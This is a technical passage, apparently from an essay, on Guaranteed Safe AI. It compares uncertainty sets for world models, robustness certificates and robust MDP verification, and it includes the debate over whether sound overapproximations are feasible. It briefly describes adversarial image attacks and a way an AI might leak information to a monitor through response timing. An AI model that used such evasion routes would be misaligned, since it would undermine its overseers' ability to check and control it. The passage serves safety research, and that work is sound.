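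The 5% chance that the set misses the true distribution also weakens the overall guarantee. Suppose the verifier proves that the collision risk is at most 1 in 10,000 under every distribution in the set. If the set misses the truth, the proof puts no limit on the risk. Counting both the collection of the records and the trip, the engineer can conclude only that the chance of a collision is at most about 5.01%. The engineer can make a miss much less likely without enlarging the set much, because the radius depends on $\delta$ only through a logarithm. Cutting $\delta$ from 1 in 20 to 1 in 20,000 raises the radius only from 0.14 to 0.18.

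A warehouse model has many state-action pairs, and each needs its own set. With 1,000 pairs and a 5% chance of a miss at each, up to 50 sets will miss on average. A planner that searches for fast routes that pass verification will tend to find those pairs, because a set that understates the danger makes a fast route look safe. Its search picks out the errors much as an attacker's would, even though the planner isn't hostile. To prevent this, the engineer has to make all 1,000 sets hold at once, for example by dividing $\delta$ by 1,000. That again gives a radius of 0.18, but requires 1,000 recorded passes for every pair, or a million in all.

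### Confidence, credible and conformal sets

Weissman's inequality produces a *confidence set*. The 95% describes the procedure. If many engineers each recorded 1,000 passes and computed a set, at least 95% of the sets would contain the true distribution. This assumes that the records are independent draws from one fixed distribution and the list of outcomes is complete. Dalrymple and colleagues give a similar example, in which an autonomous car drives a million miles without a test driver stepping in. They infer that the failure rate is probably below one per million miles. This is only probable because a car that fails once per million miles on average would still complete such a test without a failure 37% of the time. A 95% confidence set would extend to three failures per million miles.

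A Bayesian *credible set* starts from a prior, a distribution over models that expresses the engineer's beliefs before seeing the records. The records turn the prior into a posterior, and a 95% credible set holds 95% of the posterior's probability. With a flat prior on the collision rate, 1,000 clean passes put the 95% limit at 0.3%, the same as the confidence set. If the engineer instead trusts the manufacturer's safety claims about as much as 10,000 clean passes, the limit falls to 0.03%. This lets the robot do more work with the same records, but if the claims are unfounded, the limit is ten times too low and the engineer can't detect the error from the 1,000 passes.

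A *conformal set* covers the next outcome rather than the true model. Suppose a program predicts a robot's stopping distance, and an engineer has 1,000 recorded stops that the program didn't learn from. The engineer sorts the stops by how far each overran its prediction and takes the 951st smallest overrun, say 12 centimetres. The next stop will then overrun its prediction by at most 12 centimetres with a probability of at least 95%, however bad the program is. This requires only that the past stops and the next one are exchangeable, meaning any of them could equally well have come last. The number of records limits how low the guaranteed miss rate can be. A miss rate of 1 in 10,000 requires at least 9,999 recorded stops, and with fewer the set contains every possible distance.

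| Set | What it covers | What it assumes | If people change how they behave around the system | If the model class is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | The true model, in at least 95% of repeated samples | Independent records from one fixed distribution, and a class that contains the truth | Old records describe a distribution that no longer exists | No member of the class is true, so the set can't contain the truth |
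| Credible | 95% of posterior belief | A reasonable prior and a correct account of how the records arose | The posterior treats old and new records as evidence about the same thing | The prior gives the truth no probability, and data can't restore it |
| Conformal | The next outcome, in at least 95% of cases on average | Exchangeable past and future cases | Past cases no longer stand in for the next one | Coverage survives, but the set grows wider |

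A conformal set is thus the only one of the three that remains valid when the model is wrong, which matters a good deal for a neural network that nobody expects to be exactly right. However, its 95% coverage is an average over cases. Suppose 10% of stops happen on a wet floor, and the set covers every dry stop but only half of the wet ones, for 95% coverage overall. If a new planner doubles the share of wet stops to 20%, coverage falls to 90%, although neither the floor nor the brakes have changed. Statisticians can correct for this by reweighting the old records if they know how the mix has changed.

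Confidence sets for separate state-action pairs are more robust to a new mix of situations, because they describe what happens once the robot is in a given situation, however often it gets there. When the robot's earlier results influence which situations it visits, the number of records for each pair is no longer fixed in advance, so the engineer has to use a bound that holds for every sample size at once. A Bayesian posterior doesn't need such a bound, as long as its model is right.

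None of these sets remains valid if the dynamics change in a way the model has no variable for. Dalrymple and colleagues note that human drivers may become more aggressive around autonomous cars once they are used to them, which would invalidate the inference from the million miles. Warehouse workers who learn that the robot always stops may likewise begin to step out without looking, and the 1,000 recorded passes came from people who had not yet learned this. Dalrymple and colleagues also advise designers to assume that such shifts will occur, because the use of powerful AI is likely to create unprecedented situations. A classifier's certificate does not have this problem, because labelling the panda photograph does not change it.

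### Where learned sets enter

The evidence for coverage changes from level to level on the six-level scale that Dalrymple and colleagues use for world models. At Level 0, there is no explicit model, and the system's assumptions about the world are implicit in its training data. At Level 1, the model is a black-box simulator trained on data, and the designer can only test its predictions against further data. At Level 2, a learned system generates causal models and attaches probabilities to them. The designer can check whether it assigns enough probability to models that people have already proposed, for example in the scientific literature. This tests coverage, but only against possibilities that somebody has already thought of. At Level 3, human experts audit the causal models in full, whether or not machine learning helped to produce them.

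Coverage depends much less on samples at Level 4, where the model is verified against physical law, and it is automatic at Level 5, which includes every possible world. The paper predicts that engineers will write high-level models by hand where they know or control the environment, and cites controllers for aircraft and self-driving cars as precedents. It acknowledges that hand-written models may not be accurate enough for systems that deal directly with human users, the world economy or sensitive ecosystems, and would then have to be replaced by learned ones. Coverage would then depend on data, and good data are hardest to get in these domains.

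The paper also acknowledges that many learning methods are confidently wrong in novel situations. It argues that Bayesian induction solves this in principle by inferring a distribution over whole theories of the world. Exact induction is usually intractable, so the paper proposes training a neural network to approximate the posterior, or sampling from the posterior, with errors that shrink as computation grows. But an accurate posterior covers the truth only if the candidate theories included it or something close enough to it. More computation reduces the approximation error but doesn't add candidate theories.

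Even at Level 4, part of the world model is estimated. The paper notes in a footnote that a perfect model of physics wouldn't be enough to tell whether a molecule is toxic to humans, because the answer also depends on facts about human cells, which somebody has to infer cautiously from data. Likewise, the laws of friction are well known, but somebody still has to measure how slippery the warehouse floor is today.

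### The dispute over sound overapproximation

Nora Ammann, a co-author of the GS AI paper, argues for estimated sets in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. A model that is accurate without being exact, like the one in her temperature example, can assign probabilities only where evidence supports them. It can also leave out details too fine to matter. Her example is a table-tennis robot from Google DeepMind, which trained entirely in simulation. The contact between the ball and the soft rubber of the bat was the hardest thing to simulate, and the developers replaced it with three extra springs. Ammann considers this approximation good enough for the robot to beat most humans, although Google DeepMind reported that it won 13 of its 29 matches, beating all the beginners and losing to all the advanced players.

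The example shows that a crude model can support good play, but it doesn't show that such a model can be sound. Ammann acknowledges that the springs have no certified error bound. She suggests that a runtime monitor could compensate by comparing observations with the model's predictions and switching to a more cautious controller when they diverge. A monitor can work well for quantities observed on every trip, such as braking distance, but it's of little use for a collision rate that should be 1 in 10,000, because the first sign that the rate is higher may be a collision.

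The commenter who called it "risible" to claim that non-vacuous sound overapproximations are feasible was Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who gave the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. His comment also appears in the forum listing *All of Zac Hatfield-Dodds's Comments + Replies*. He worked on a doctorate in software testing and verification before joining Anthropic, and says he was offered co-authorship of the GS AI paper. He thinks runtime monitoring is an excellent idea, but that it would be pointless for anyone who believed they had a guarantee. However, the guarantee is conditional on coverage, and a monitor checks that condition. His objection still shows how much the word "guaranteed" depends on a condition that needs monitoring.

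An older exchange in the same record comes close to the comparison with norm balls. Hatfield-Dodds offered $1,000 to anyone who could take an image network with at least 99% accuracy on handwritten digits and find the largest possible change in the probability it assigns to a class. He called this a far easier problem than proving an advanced AI system safe. Vanessa Kosoy, who researches mathematical theories of alignment, replied that he was attacking a straw man. She wanted theorems that start from broad assumptions about the world, such as simple fundamental laws and limits on computational complexity, and that don't mention a particular dataset. In a later comment she described a path from theory to engineering in which engineers track the differences between model and reality and make sure they are bounded or irrelevant. Her answer deals with the digit problem but leaves the difficulty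 of bounding those differences.

Such bounds look hardest to find for human behaviour. Another commenter under Ammann's post asked how anyone would produce a sound overapproximation of human psychology. Someone who replied interpreted the proposal as assuming that people are safe from any manipulative message carrying fewer than $N$ bits of information, and then keeping the AI's output below $N$. They conceded that nobody knows a good value for $N$, and pointed out that an AI might leak extra information through the time it takes to answer. An engineer can choose $N$ as freely as a researcher chooses the radius of a norm ball, but that choice does not determine whether people are in fact safe below $N$.

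Andrew Dickson's objection is more general. He expects guarantees only about rough approximations of the world, and in a passage that Ammann quotes, he says that a verifier would need detailed data about the world's initial state. She answers that a model can do without complete initial data if it bounds a quantity rather than predicting it exactly. She is right that complete data isn't always needed, since the half-speed certificate for the junction didn't require knowing where each worker was standing. But the bounds themselves still need a source, which in the warehouse was records.

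Dickson also says he would find the claims much more reasonable if advocates spoke of rough estimates of failure rates, but he takes them to be promising failure rates of 0%. Martinez Suñe replied that the approach does not depend on a 0% failure rate, since the safety specification can itself be about probabilities of harm. That corrects the figure, but part of the objection remains, because a certificate about the real robot needs both a theorem and an estimate. The theorem is that the bound of 1 in 10,000 holds under every model in the set, and the estimate is that the set contains this warehouse.

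Dalrymple and colleagues also respond to the objection that the world is too complex to model. They argue that the most worrying scenarios involve an AI that reliably carries out complicated plans, and that if such an AI is possible, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible too. But a planner that succeeds 99 times in 100 may be dangerous, and a model good enough for that planner could still be far too rough to show that a rare side effect happens less than once in 10,000 trips. They argue more convincingly that every approach to safety, including testing, depends on beliefs about the world that may be false, and that a world model at least makes those beliefs explicit so others can challenge them.

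Neither side has shown whether sound, useful sets are generally feasible, and the answer probably depends on the margin for error. If a machine normally runs at 30 degrees and becomes dangerous at 50, a wide set around the best estimate can still exclude danger. The junction at full speed has a nominal risk of 0.4 in 10,000 and a limit of 1 in 10,000, so almost any sound set will include risks above the limit. Hatfield-Dodds's verdict looks too sweeping for cases like the machine, but about right for many cases like the junction.

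### What the norm ball leaves out

Robustness researchers avoid the problem of coverage by choosing their set, but critics have long objected to the choice. Mangal and colleagues trace the objection to Gilmer and colleagues, who questioned in 2018 whether the attacks in the literature resembled anything that real attackers do. Critics say the norm ball excludes some changes that real attackers can make and allows others that they can't. Researchers have fooled face recognition with patterned spectacles, and have made a vision system read a stop sign as a speed limit sign by sticking patches on it. Both attacks change a few pixels by a large amount, which takes the image far outside a small $\ell_\infty$ ball. Yet the ball lets an attacker adjust every pixel independently, which someone who can only put stickers on a road sign cannot do to the image from a car's camera.

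Mangal and colleagues defend norm-ball robustness as a minimum requirement for any classifier in a security-critical role. If noise that no person can see changes a network's answer, the network must be relying on something unrelated to what the image shows. They add that the tools carry over to other kinds of change. The rotated copies of a photograph do not form a norm ball, but the angle of rotation is a single number, and a certifier can bound the network's output over a range of angles. They also doubt that anyone can formally define "looks the same to a person", which would be the natural replacement for the ball.

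This is a fair answer to the objection that norm-ball robustness is too weak, because a minimum may be incomplete and still worth having. It is a weaker answer to the objection that the requirement is too strong. A car whose vision network fails only under alterations that nobody can make to its camera images may be safe on the road, and losing accuracy to resist those alterations has no benefit. The estimated set has an advantage here because the engineer has no reason to include a braking distance that physics and the records both exclude, whereas the norm ball includes every pattern of pixels within its radius, whether or not anyone could produce it.

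Another criticism is that a certificate can be attached to a wrong label. In *Position*, Cullen and colleagues stress that a certificate gives only a distance to the nearest input with a different label, so an attacked image can also be certified. Suppose the earlier two-pixel network answers "gibbon" whenever the score is not positive. An attacker moves the pixels from 0.6 and 0.3 to 0.35 and 0.55, a change of 0.25 in each, and the score falls from 0.3 to −0.2. No further change of up to 0.05 per pixel can raise the score above −0.1, so a certifier working at radius 0.05 correctly certifies the label "gibbon".

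Mangal and colleagues prove that if a classifier answers only when the certifier succeeds, and the attacker stays within the certified radius, then no input that gets an answer is an adversarial example. The original image lies within the radius of the altered one, and the certificate guarantees that everything within that radius has the same label, so the two labels agree. The theorem does not rule out the attack in the example, because that attacker moved five times as far as the radius. At radius 0.25, certification would have failed, because the original panda lies inside that ball. Even when the theorem applies, it guarantees only that the label matches the original's, which may be wrong.

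*Position* adds that certificates can help attackers by showing them where not to search, and recommends showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model. It regards the absence of a certificate as the only reliable information that current methods give a user. That is too harsh when the defender knows how far an attacker can go, but defenders rarely know this.

A classifier's certificate is therefore conditional too, and a company that relies on it for security is assuming that attackers will stay within the certified radius. Statistical methods can do little to support that assumption, since attackers don't behave like independent draws from a fixed distribution. But the certified accuracies of 35% at radius 8/255 and 65% at 2/255 are true whatever attackers do. A certificate for the robot's route is of interest only if its set contains the real warehouse, so it always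 needs an empirical claim.

Certified action is harder than certified classification here because an engineer can't change the radius as a researcher can. A researcher who finds 35% certified accuracy at 8/255 discouraging may correctly report 65% at 2/255 instead. If an engineer with 1,000 records finds a radius of 0.14 too wide and uses 0.05, Weissman's inequality gives an upper bound of 293 on the probability that the uncertainty set misses the true distribution. Since no probability exceeds 1, that bound gives no guarantee of coverage.

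## Independent coordinates against uncertainty with shared causes

Weissman's inequality gives the warehouse engineer a separate uncertainty set for each state-action pair. The engineer must still decide which combinations of distributions from these sets the verifier has to consider. The simplest rule is to allow every combination, so that the worst distribution at the junction can occur together with the worst distribution everywhere else. An $\ell_\infty$ ball likewise lets each pixel vary independently of the others. Researchers call such a set *rectangular*, because in a rectangle any permitted horizontal coordinate can go with any permitted vertical one. Grand-Clément's lecture notes, *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026), give boxes in any number of dimensions as the standard example, and an $\ell_\infty$ ball is such a box.

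However, the unknowns in a world model often share a cause, and a rectangular set does not capture the resulting dependence between them. For instance, a person's intention affects each step they take.

### One wind and two legs

In an invented example, a delivery drone flies a route with two legs. Nobody knows the wind, which a single number $x$ between 0 and 1 describes. The drone fails on the first leg with probability $0.1x$ and on the second with probability $0.1(1-x)$, so a wind that is bad for one leg is good for the other. If the same wind blows throughout, the chance of failing somewhere on the route is

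$$1 - (1 - 0.1x)\bigl(1 - 0.1(1-x)\bigr) = 0.1 - 0.01\,x(1-x).$$

This is largest when $x$ is 0 or 1, where it equals 10%.

A rectangular set only constrains each leg's failure probability to lie between 0 and 10%. Its worst case puts both legs at 10%, for a total failure probability of $1 - 0.9^2 = 19\%$. No constant wind could produce this, since $x$ would have to be 1 on the first leg and 0 on the second. Interval bound propagation led to the same error earlier with the neurons $z_1$ and $z_2$. On a route of twenty alternating legs, the worst-case failure probability is about 65% with one shared wind and about 88% with a rectangular set.

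The rectangular answer is still sound, because the rectangular set contains every case that a shared wind can produce, but it makes the verifier reject more routes. With a limit of 12%, the verifier would certify the two-leg route under a shared wind but reject it under the rectangular set.

Minimising the rectangular worst case can also lead a planner to choose the worse of two actions. Suppose a sheltered route fails 15% of the time in any wind, while the exposed route has a rectangular worst-case failure rate of 19% but is safer than the sheltered route in every possible wind. The planner will still choose the sheltered route.

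A rectangular set exaggerates risk most when a shared cause helps in one place and hurts in another, because the worst cases then conflict. If both legs failed with probability $0.1x$, then $x = 1$ would be worst for both, and 19% would be the correct worst-case failure probability even for a shared wind. Similarly, a wetter warehouse floor lengthens every braking distance, so treating the distances as independent adds nothing to the worst case, as long as longer braking distances are never safer.

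Rectangular sets can be too pessimistic even without a shared cause. If the engineer estimates 1,000 state-action pairs from separate records, the set allows all 1,000 estimates to be wrong in the dangerous direction at once, which would almost never happen with independent sampling errors.

### Why rectangular sets are easy to compute with

A Markov decision process, or MDP, is a model in which the next state depends only on the present state and the action taken. Each transition earns a reward $r(s,a,s')$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1 makes later rewards count for less. A robust MDP replaces the known transition probabilities $P$ with an uncertainty set $\mathcal{P}$ and looks for the policy with the best worst case,

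$$\max_\pi \min_{P \in \mathcal{P}} R(\pi, P),$$

where $R$ is the expected total of discounted rewards. Researchers often describe the inner minimum as the move of an imaginary adversary who sees the policy and picks the transition probabilities.

The set is $(s,a)$-rectangular if it consists of a separate set $\mathcal{P}_{sa}$ for each state-action pair and allows every combination. The best worst-case value $v(s)$ of each state then satisfies the robust Bellman equation,

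$$v(s) = \max_{a} \min_{p \in \mathcal{P}_{sa}} \sum_{s'} p(s')\bigl[r(s,a,s') + \gamma\, v(s')\bigr].$$

The same idea works for a risk over a fixed number of steps. Let $h(s)$ be the worst-case probability of harm from state $s$. It equals 1 once harm has occurred and 0 once the drone has arrived. Elsewhere, $h(s) = \min_a \max_{p} \sum_{s'} p(s')h(s')$. On the drone's route, which leaves no choice of action, the verifier works backwards:

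1. At the start of the second leg, the risk is at most 0.1, which occurs at $x = 0$.
2. At the start of the first leg, the drone fails with probability $0.1x$ and otherwise faces the 0.1 from the previous step. The total is $0.1x + (1 - 0.1x) \times 0.1 = 0.1 + 0.09x$, which is at most 0.19, at $x = 1$.

The verifier carries only the number 0.1 back to the first leg, without recording which wind produced it. This makes the method fast but raises the result from 10% to 19%.

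Each maximum over $p$ also usually takes little computation. For the junction's set from Weissman's inequality, the verifier only has to sort the ten outcomes by danger, then move as much probability as the radius allows from the safest to the most dangerous.

For problems without a fixed end, a computer applies the Bellman equation repeatedly. Grand-Clément shows that each sweep over the states multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, about 690 sweeps cut the error a thousandfold. The work per sweep grows with the number of states and actions, not with the number of combinations of distributions.

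But the number of states can be enormous. Ten workers who can each stand in any of 50 places have about $10^{17}$ possible arrangements. A practical verifier would have to group states together, which would make its bounds loose, like those of certifiers for large neural networks.

An $\ell_\infty$ ball is also rectangular, but exact certification over it is NP-complete for neural networks. This is because each pixel feeds many neurons, so the network couples changes that the ball leaves independent. In a rectangular MDP, the distribution for one state-action pair affects only what follows from that pair, and the calculation depends on the future only through $v$. A rectangular world model with a manageable number of states is therefore much easier to certify exactly than a network over a norm ball.

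### Links within one state

An *s-rectangular* set keeps the links between actions in the same state but lets the adversary choose separately for each state. In the earlier example, one of two aisles is wet, but nobody knows which. Suppose the robot slips 10% of the time in a wet aisle and never in a dry one. An $(s,a)$-rectangular set includes the case where both aisles are wet, so every policy has a worst-case risk of 10%. An s-rectangular set can exclude that case, so a robot that picks its aisle by a fair coin toss has a risk of 5%, whichever aisle is wet.

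This is why the best policy for an s-rectangular set may have to be randomised, whereas an $(s,a)$-rectangular set always has a deterministic best policy. Grand-Clément remarks that randomised policies may be hard to explain to practitioners, for example in healthcare. They would also be hard to certify with a gatekeeper that checks one proposed action at a time. After the coin flip, the chosen aisle again has a worst-case risk of 10%, so the gatekeeper would have to certify the procedure for choosing and verify that the coin is fair.

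The extra computation is modest. *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with $s$-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets* (2026) considers sets in which all the actions in a state share one budget of error,

$$\sum_a d_a(p_{sa}, \bar p_{sa}) \le \kappa.$$

Here $\bar p_{sa}$ is the nominal distribution, $d_a$ measures the distance from it, and $\kappa$ is the budget. For a broad class of such sets, the paper reduces the Bellman update to a small number of highly structured projection problems, where the task is to find the nearest point in a set.

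Neither kind of set helps with the wind, which links different states.

### Why links between states are hard

Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem proved in 2013 that finding the best robust policy is strongly NP-hard for general uncertainty sets, as Goyal and Grand-Clement report in *Robust Markov Decision Process* (2018). "Strongly" means that the problem stays hard even when all the numbers in it are small. *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) notes that it also stays hard under convexity, which makes many other optimisation problems easy.

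Even computing the worst case of a fixed policy is NP-hard in general, which matters more for GS AI because this is the verifier's job. Grand-Clément adapts a proof by Goh and coauthors that starts from an old puzzle. Given some towns and one-way roads between them, is there a round trip that visits every town exactly once? The proof turns this into a question about a robust MDP:

1. Each town is a state with only one action, so the policy has nothing to decide. The traveller earns a reward of 1 whenever they are in the home town.
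2. The adversary chooses the probability of taking each road. The probabilities of the roads out of each town must add up to 1, and so must those of the roads into it.
3. Because of the condition on incoming roads, the average time to return home cannot exceed the number of towns, $n$. The total reward is lowest if the traveller comes home exactly every $n$ steps, which gives $1/(1-\gamma^n)$.
4. The adversary can achieve this minimum only if the full round trip exists.

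With four towns and $\gamma = 0.5$, the minimum is 16/15, or about 1.067. A verifier that could determine whether the worst case is that low would also solve the puzzle, and nobody knows a fast general method for solving it. The problem is hard because the condition on incoming roads makes the choice in one town depend on the choices in the others. Without that condition, the set would be rectangular and the problem would be easy.

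Grand-Clément reports that when the uncertainty is instead between just two complete models, finding the policy with the best worst case is NP-hard, and so is finding the policy with the best average. But a proposed policy is easy to check if it is stationary, meaning that it treats the same state the same way every time. The verifier evaluates the policy once in each model and takes the worse result.

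This asymmetry suits GS AI because only the planner has to do the hard search. If the planner misses the best policy, the system loses some performance, but the certificate for the policy it proposes remains valid.

Links between states also affect what a certificate can cover. Grand-Clément gives an example in which one unknown probability governs two states. If the system certainly starts in the second state, the best policy always takes the first action there. If it is equally likely to start in either state, the best policy takes each action half the time in the second state. Combined with the best action in the first state, this mix guarantees an average reward of 0.25, while always taking the first action in the second state guarantees 0. Mixing hedges between the states because the value of the unknown probability that is worst for one is good for the other.

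In that example, no single policy is best for every starting point. A verifier therefore could not keep a table of the best certified action for each state, and would have to evaluate the plan as a whole. Grand-Clément proves that, among compact convex sets, only s-rectangular ones guarantee a policy that is best from every starting point whatever the rewards are.

### Factor models

Goyal and Grand-Clement tried to keep links between states without making the computation intractable. They object that rectangular sets let the adversary perturb each state separately even when the transitions depend on common underlying factors. In their model, every transition distribution is a mixture of the same $r$ factors,

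$$P_{sa} = \sum_{i=1}^{r} u_{sa}^{i}\, w_i.$$

Each factor $w_i$ is an uncertain distribution over next states, and the weights $u_{sa}^i$ are known. In the warehouse, one factor might describe where a hurried worker ends up and another where an unhurried worker does. The weights would then be the known shares of hurried and unhurried workers at each place. A change to the "hurried" factor affects every place where people hurry.

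Without restrictions, this model can represent any uncertainty set, so it is as intractable as the general problem. Goyal and Grand-Clement therefore assume that each factor varies independently of the others, which is called r-rectangularity. With this assumption, they obtain an efficient algorithm and a deterministic optimal policy.

Goyal and Grand-Clement tested the model on two numerical examples, deriving the factors from the estimated transition probabilities. The policy that was best for those estimates could perform much worse after small changes in the parameters. The factor-based robust policy had a better worst case than a policy based on an s-rectangular set, and it also did better under the nominal parameters and in empirical tests. They conclude that factor sets handle uncertainty less conservatively.

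A later result weakens that conclusion. Grand-Clément, Si and Wang (2024) proved in *Dynamic Programming—Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* that dynamic programming, the step-by-step method behind the Bellman equation, works for all rewards only if the uncertainty set is s-rectangular or $(s,a)$-rectangular. Factor sets with independent factors allow it only when the reward doesn't depend on the next state. In that case, a policy has the same worst-case value over the factor set as over the smallest rectangular set that contains it.

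When rewards don't depend on the next state, a factor does harm only by sending the system to bad states, and a state is equally bad wherever the system came from. The worst version of the "hurried" factor is therefore the same in every state. An adversary who could choose it separately for each state would choose the same version everywhere, so the link between states makes no difference. Grand-Clément and colleagues generalise this into a test of whether a single member of the set can be the worst one in every state at once.

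So the gains in the 2018 experiments probably came from comparing sets of different sizes or shapes, rather than from the links between states. Those experiments used rewards that ignore the next state, so if the s-rectangular set had been the smallest one containing the factor set, the two robust policies should have had the same worst case.

The wind fails the test, because $x = 1$ is worst on the first leg and $x = 0$ is worst on the second. No model with independent factors can represent it, since the theorem implies that the shared and rectangular worst cases would then be equal, and here they are 10% and 19%. The links that would make certificates less pessimistic are the same ones that the fast method cannot handle.

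Factor models become hard again when rewards depend on the next state, for instance because the cost of a trip depends on where it starts and where it ends. Grand-Clément proves that evaluating a fixed policy is then NP-hard even with a single factor, though that factor is a whole distribution over next states and can have as many unknowns as there are states.

### Linked changes to an image

Robustness research also uses sets whose coordinates are linked. In an $\ell_2$ ball, moving one pixel a long way limits how far the others can move, so this standard norm ball is not rectangular. Researchers can also give each pixel its own radius. In the earlier two-pixel network, with its score of $x_1 - x_2$, the label could flip when both pixels could move by 0.2. If the first pixel can still move by 0.2 but the second by only 0.05, the lowest score is 0.05, and the label is certified. This set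 is still a box, so an ordinary range-tracking certifier can handle it.

A change in lighting is more like the wind, because it affects both pixels at once. If it brightens them by the same amount, the score $x_1 - x_2$ doesn't change. The network is therefore robust to any such change that keeps the pixels within their permitted range, even though it isn't robust over the box of radius 0.2. As with the drone, a certifier that doesn't account for the common cause fails to issue a certificate that it could have issued.

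Pixels respond to rotation in a more complicated way. A certifier can divide the range of angles into short intervals and enclose all the images for each interval in a box. The boxes don't capture how the pixels change together, but short intervals keep the boxes small. This is practical for a single angle, but three unknowns with 100 intervals each require a million boxes.

The number of independent coordinates matters even more for randomized smoothing. The corners of an $\ell_\infty$ ball of radius $\epsilon$ in $d$ dimensions are a straight-line distance of $\epsilon\sqrt{d}$ from its centre, so an $\ell_2$ certificate needs at least that radius to cover the ball. A 224 by 224 pixel colour image has 150,528 values, whose square root is about 388. If colour values are scaled from 0 to 1, covering an $\ell_\infty$ ball of radius 8/255 takes an $\ell_2$ radius of about 12.2.

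At best, 100,000 unanimous votes certify a radius of 3.8 times the noise level $\sigma$. To reach the required radius, the noise would need a standard deviation of about 3.2, more than three times the range from black to white, and no useful classifier could recognise much through it. A sharper analysis of the votes alone can't remove the factor $\sqrt{d}$, because if the underlying network weighs all values equally, shifting each by $\epsilon$ moves the input the full distance $\epsilon\sqrt{d}$ in the direction that changes the label.

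The problem disappears if brightness is the only unknown, because a developer can add noise to that single number and the dimension is 1. Known causes make certification easier for classifiers as well as for actions, so the contrast with GS AI is weaker than a comparison with $\ell_\infty$ balls alone would suggest.

### What the formal definition can express

In the formal definition of GS AI, the world model returns a set of distributions for each state-action pair. If the verifier may pick any member of each set independently, the result is an $(s,a)$-rectangular set, whatever the engineer intended. Under this definition, the drone's engineer cannot specify that the wind on the second leg is the same as on the first.

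Links also disappear if the verifier chooses the worst case afresh at each step, after the current state and action are known. For a stationary policy, Grand-Clément proves that this gives the same worst case as the smallest $(s,a)$-rectangular set containing the original one. An engineer who describes one shared wind but uses such a verifier gets 19% again.

The engineer can avoid this by using a set of complete world models, one for each value of $x$, and requiring the verifier to stay within one model for the whole route. The formal definition also allows this if the state includes the wind. Before take-off, the model returns a set that covers every possible wind. Each later transition carries the wind forward unchanged, and the drone does not observe it. The worst case is then 10%. A probability distribution over complete models also preserves the link. If every $x$ is equally likely,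 the average risk is about 9.8%, but this is not a worst-case guarantee.

But real winds change, and if the wind can turn completely between the legs, 19% is the right answer. The certificate for 10% then relies on a set that doesn't include the wind's actual behavior. The engineer can also assume something in between, such as a wind that changes by at most 0.1 from one leg to the next. The verifier can handle this by working backwards as before, with the current wind as part of the state.

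| What the wind may do | Worst case, 2 legs | Worst case, 20 legs |
|---|---|---|
| Stay the same throughout | 10.0% | 65.1% |
| Change by up to 0.1 between legs | 10.9% | 68.5% |
| Change to anything between legs | 19.0% | 87.8% |

Even the weaker assumption removes most of the extra pessimism, but the engineer still needs evidence that the transitions are linked in the way it assumes, since this may be false. Using the rectangular set doesn't require this assumption, so it is the safer choice when nobody knows how the unknowns are related.

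The same choice arises with people. Suppose a worker in the aisle is heading for one of two doors. A rectangular set allows the worker to switch doors at every step and so block the robot indefinitely. If the worker's destination is fixed, the aisle soon clears, and the verifier needs to check only two models. But workers do turn back for things they have forgotten, so the engineer should allow for some changes of mind, even though this makes the robot slower.

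The amount of computation needed depends mainly on how many shared unknowns there are. For the twenty-leg route with a constant wind, checking eleven evenly spaced values of $x$ determines the worst case to within 0.2 percentage points, because the risk changes by at most 0.04 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1. Six unknowns at eleven values each would take about 1.8 million evaluations, and twenty would take about $7 \times 10^{20}$. Other methods can do much better than a plain grid on some problems, but the hardness results make it unlikely that any method works well on all of them.

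Structure therefore helps a verifier to certify actions where a few well-understood causes link many transitions, as in a warehouse or on a flight path. Ruling out impossible combinations is then practical. In an economy, the shared causes are too numerous to sweep and too poorly understood to justify many links. A verifier would have to use rectangular sets or other loose bounds, and would probably refuse many safe actions.

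## One decision against errors that accumulate over a horizon

A certificate for the panda photograph covers one output, but the warehouse robot's certificate has to cover a whole trip, in which each step depends on the ones before it. The number of steps a guarantee must cover is its horizon.

### A small chance of error at every step

In a footnote, Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple example of how a guarantee can reflect doubts about the world model. Suppose a verifier proves that a policy is safe for $n$ steps according to the model, and the model is wrong with probability at most $e$ at each step. The policy should then be safe in the real world with probability at least

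$$(1-e)^n.$$

For $e = 0.001$ and $n = 1{,}000$, this is about 37%. If the robot takes ten steps a second, a model that is right 99.9% of the time supports only this weak guarantee for a 100-second trip.

Multiplying by $1-e$ at each step is valid only if the chance of an error stays at or below $e$ given that all earlier steps went well, an assumption left implicit in the footnote. Independent errors satisfy it. An engineer who knows only the overall chance of an error at each step has to use the union bound, which adds these chances and gives a probability of safety of at least $1 - ne$. Here $1 - ne$ is zero, so the bound is vacuous.

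The union bound can be exact. Suppose the model is wrong at exactly one of the 1,000 steps on every trip, and that step is equally likely to be any of them. The chance of an error at each step is 0.001, but every trip contains an error. At the other extreme, suppose somebody waxes the floor on one day in 1,000, and the model is wrong at every step on that day and never on other days. The chance of an error at each step is again 0.001, but 99.9% of trips are free of errors.

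The two formulas nearly agree when $ne$ is small, so the choice between them hardly matters for strong guarantees. Under both, keeping the risk over 1,000 steps below 1 in 10,000 requires $e$ to be about 1 in 10 million. But if all errors share one cause, the waxed floor, $e$ can be as high as 1 in 10,000.

The sets that the engineer estimated from records are like the waxed floor. If the set for the brakes excludes the true failure rate, it does so at every step of every trip, so the robot doesn't face a new 5% chance of a miss each time it moves. Longer trips therefore don't make the set less likely to contain the true rate, but they do increase the harm that can occur under the distributions inside the set.

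### How far two models can drift apart

The *simulation lemma*, a standard result in reinforcement learning, limits how wrong an evaluation of a policy can be if it uses an approximate model in place of the true one. Let $r$ now stand for the largest $L_1$ distance, in any state, between the two models' distributions over the next state. The lemma's simplest form concerns the probability of harm within $H$ steps. It treats harm as a state that the robot can never leave, so the robot has come to harm within $H$ steps exactly if it is in that state at step $H$. The derivation tracks the $L_1$ distance between the two models' predictions of where the robot is:

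1. Both models start from the same state, so the distance is 0.
2. At each step, the distance can grow only because the models' transition probabilities differ, which adds at most $r$. The distance already there can't grow, because applying the same transition probabilities to two distributions never moves them further apart.
3. After $H$ steps, the distance is therefore at most $Hr$.
4. The $L_1$ distance counts every shifted bit of probability twice, so the two models' probabilities of harm differ by at most $Hr/2$.

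With $r = 0.14$, the radius that 1,000 recorded passes gave, the bound is 0.98 after 14 steps and exceeds 1 at the fifteenth.

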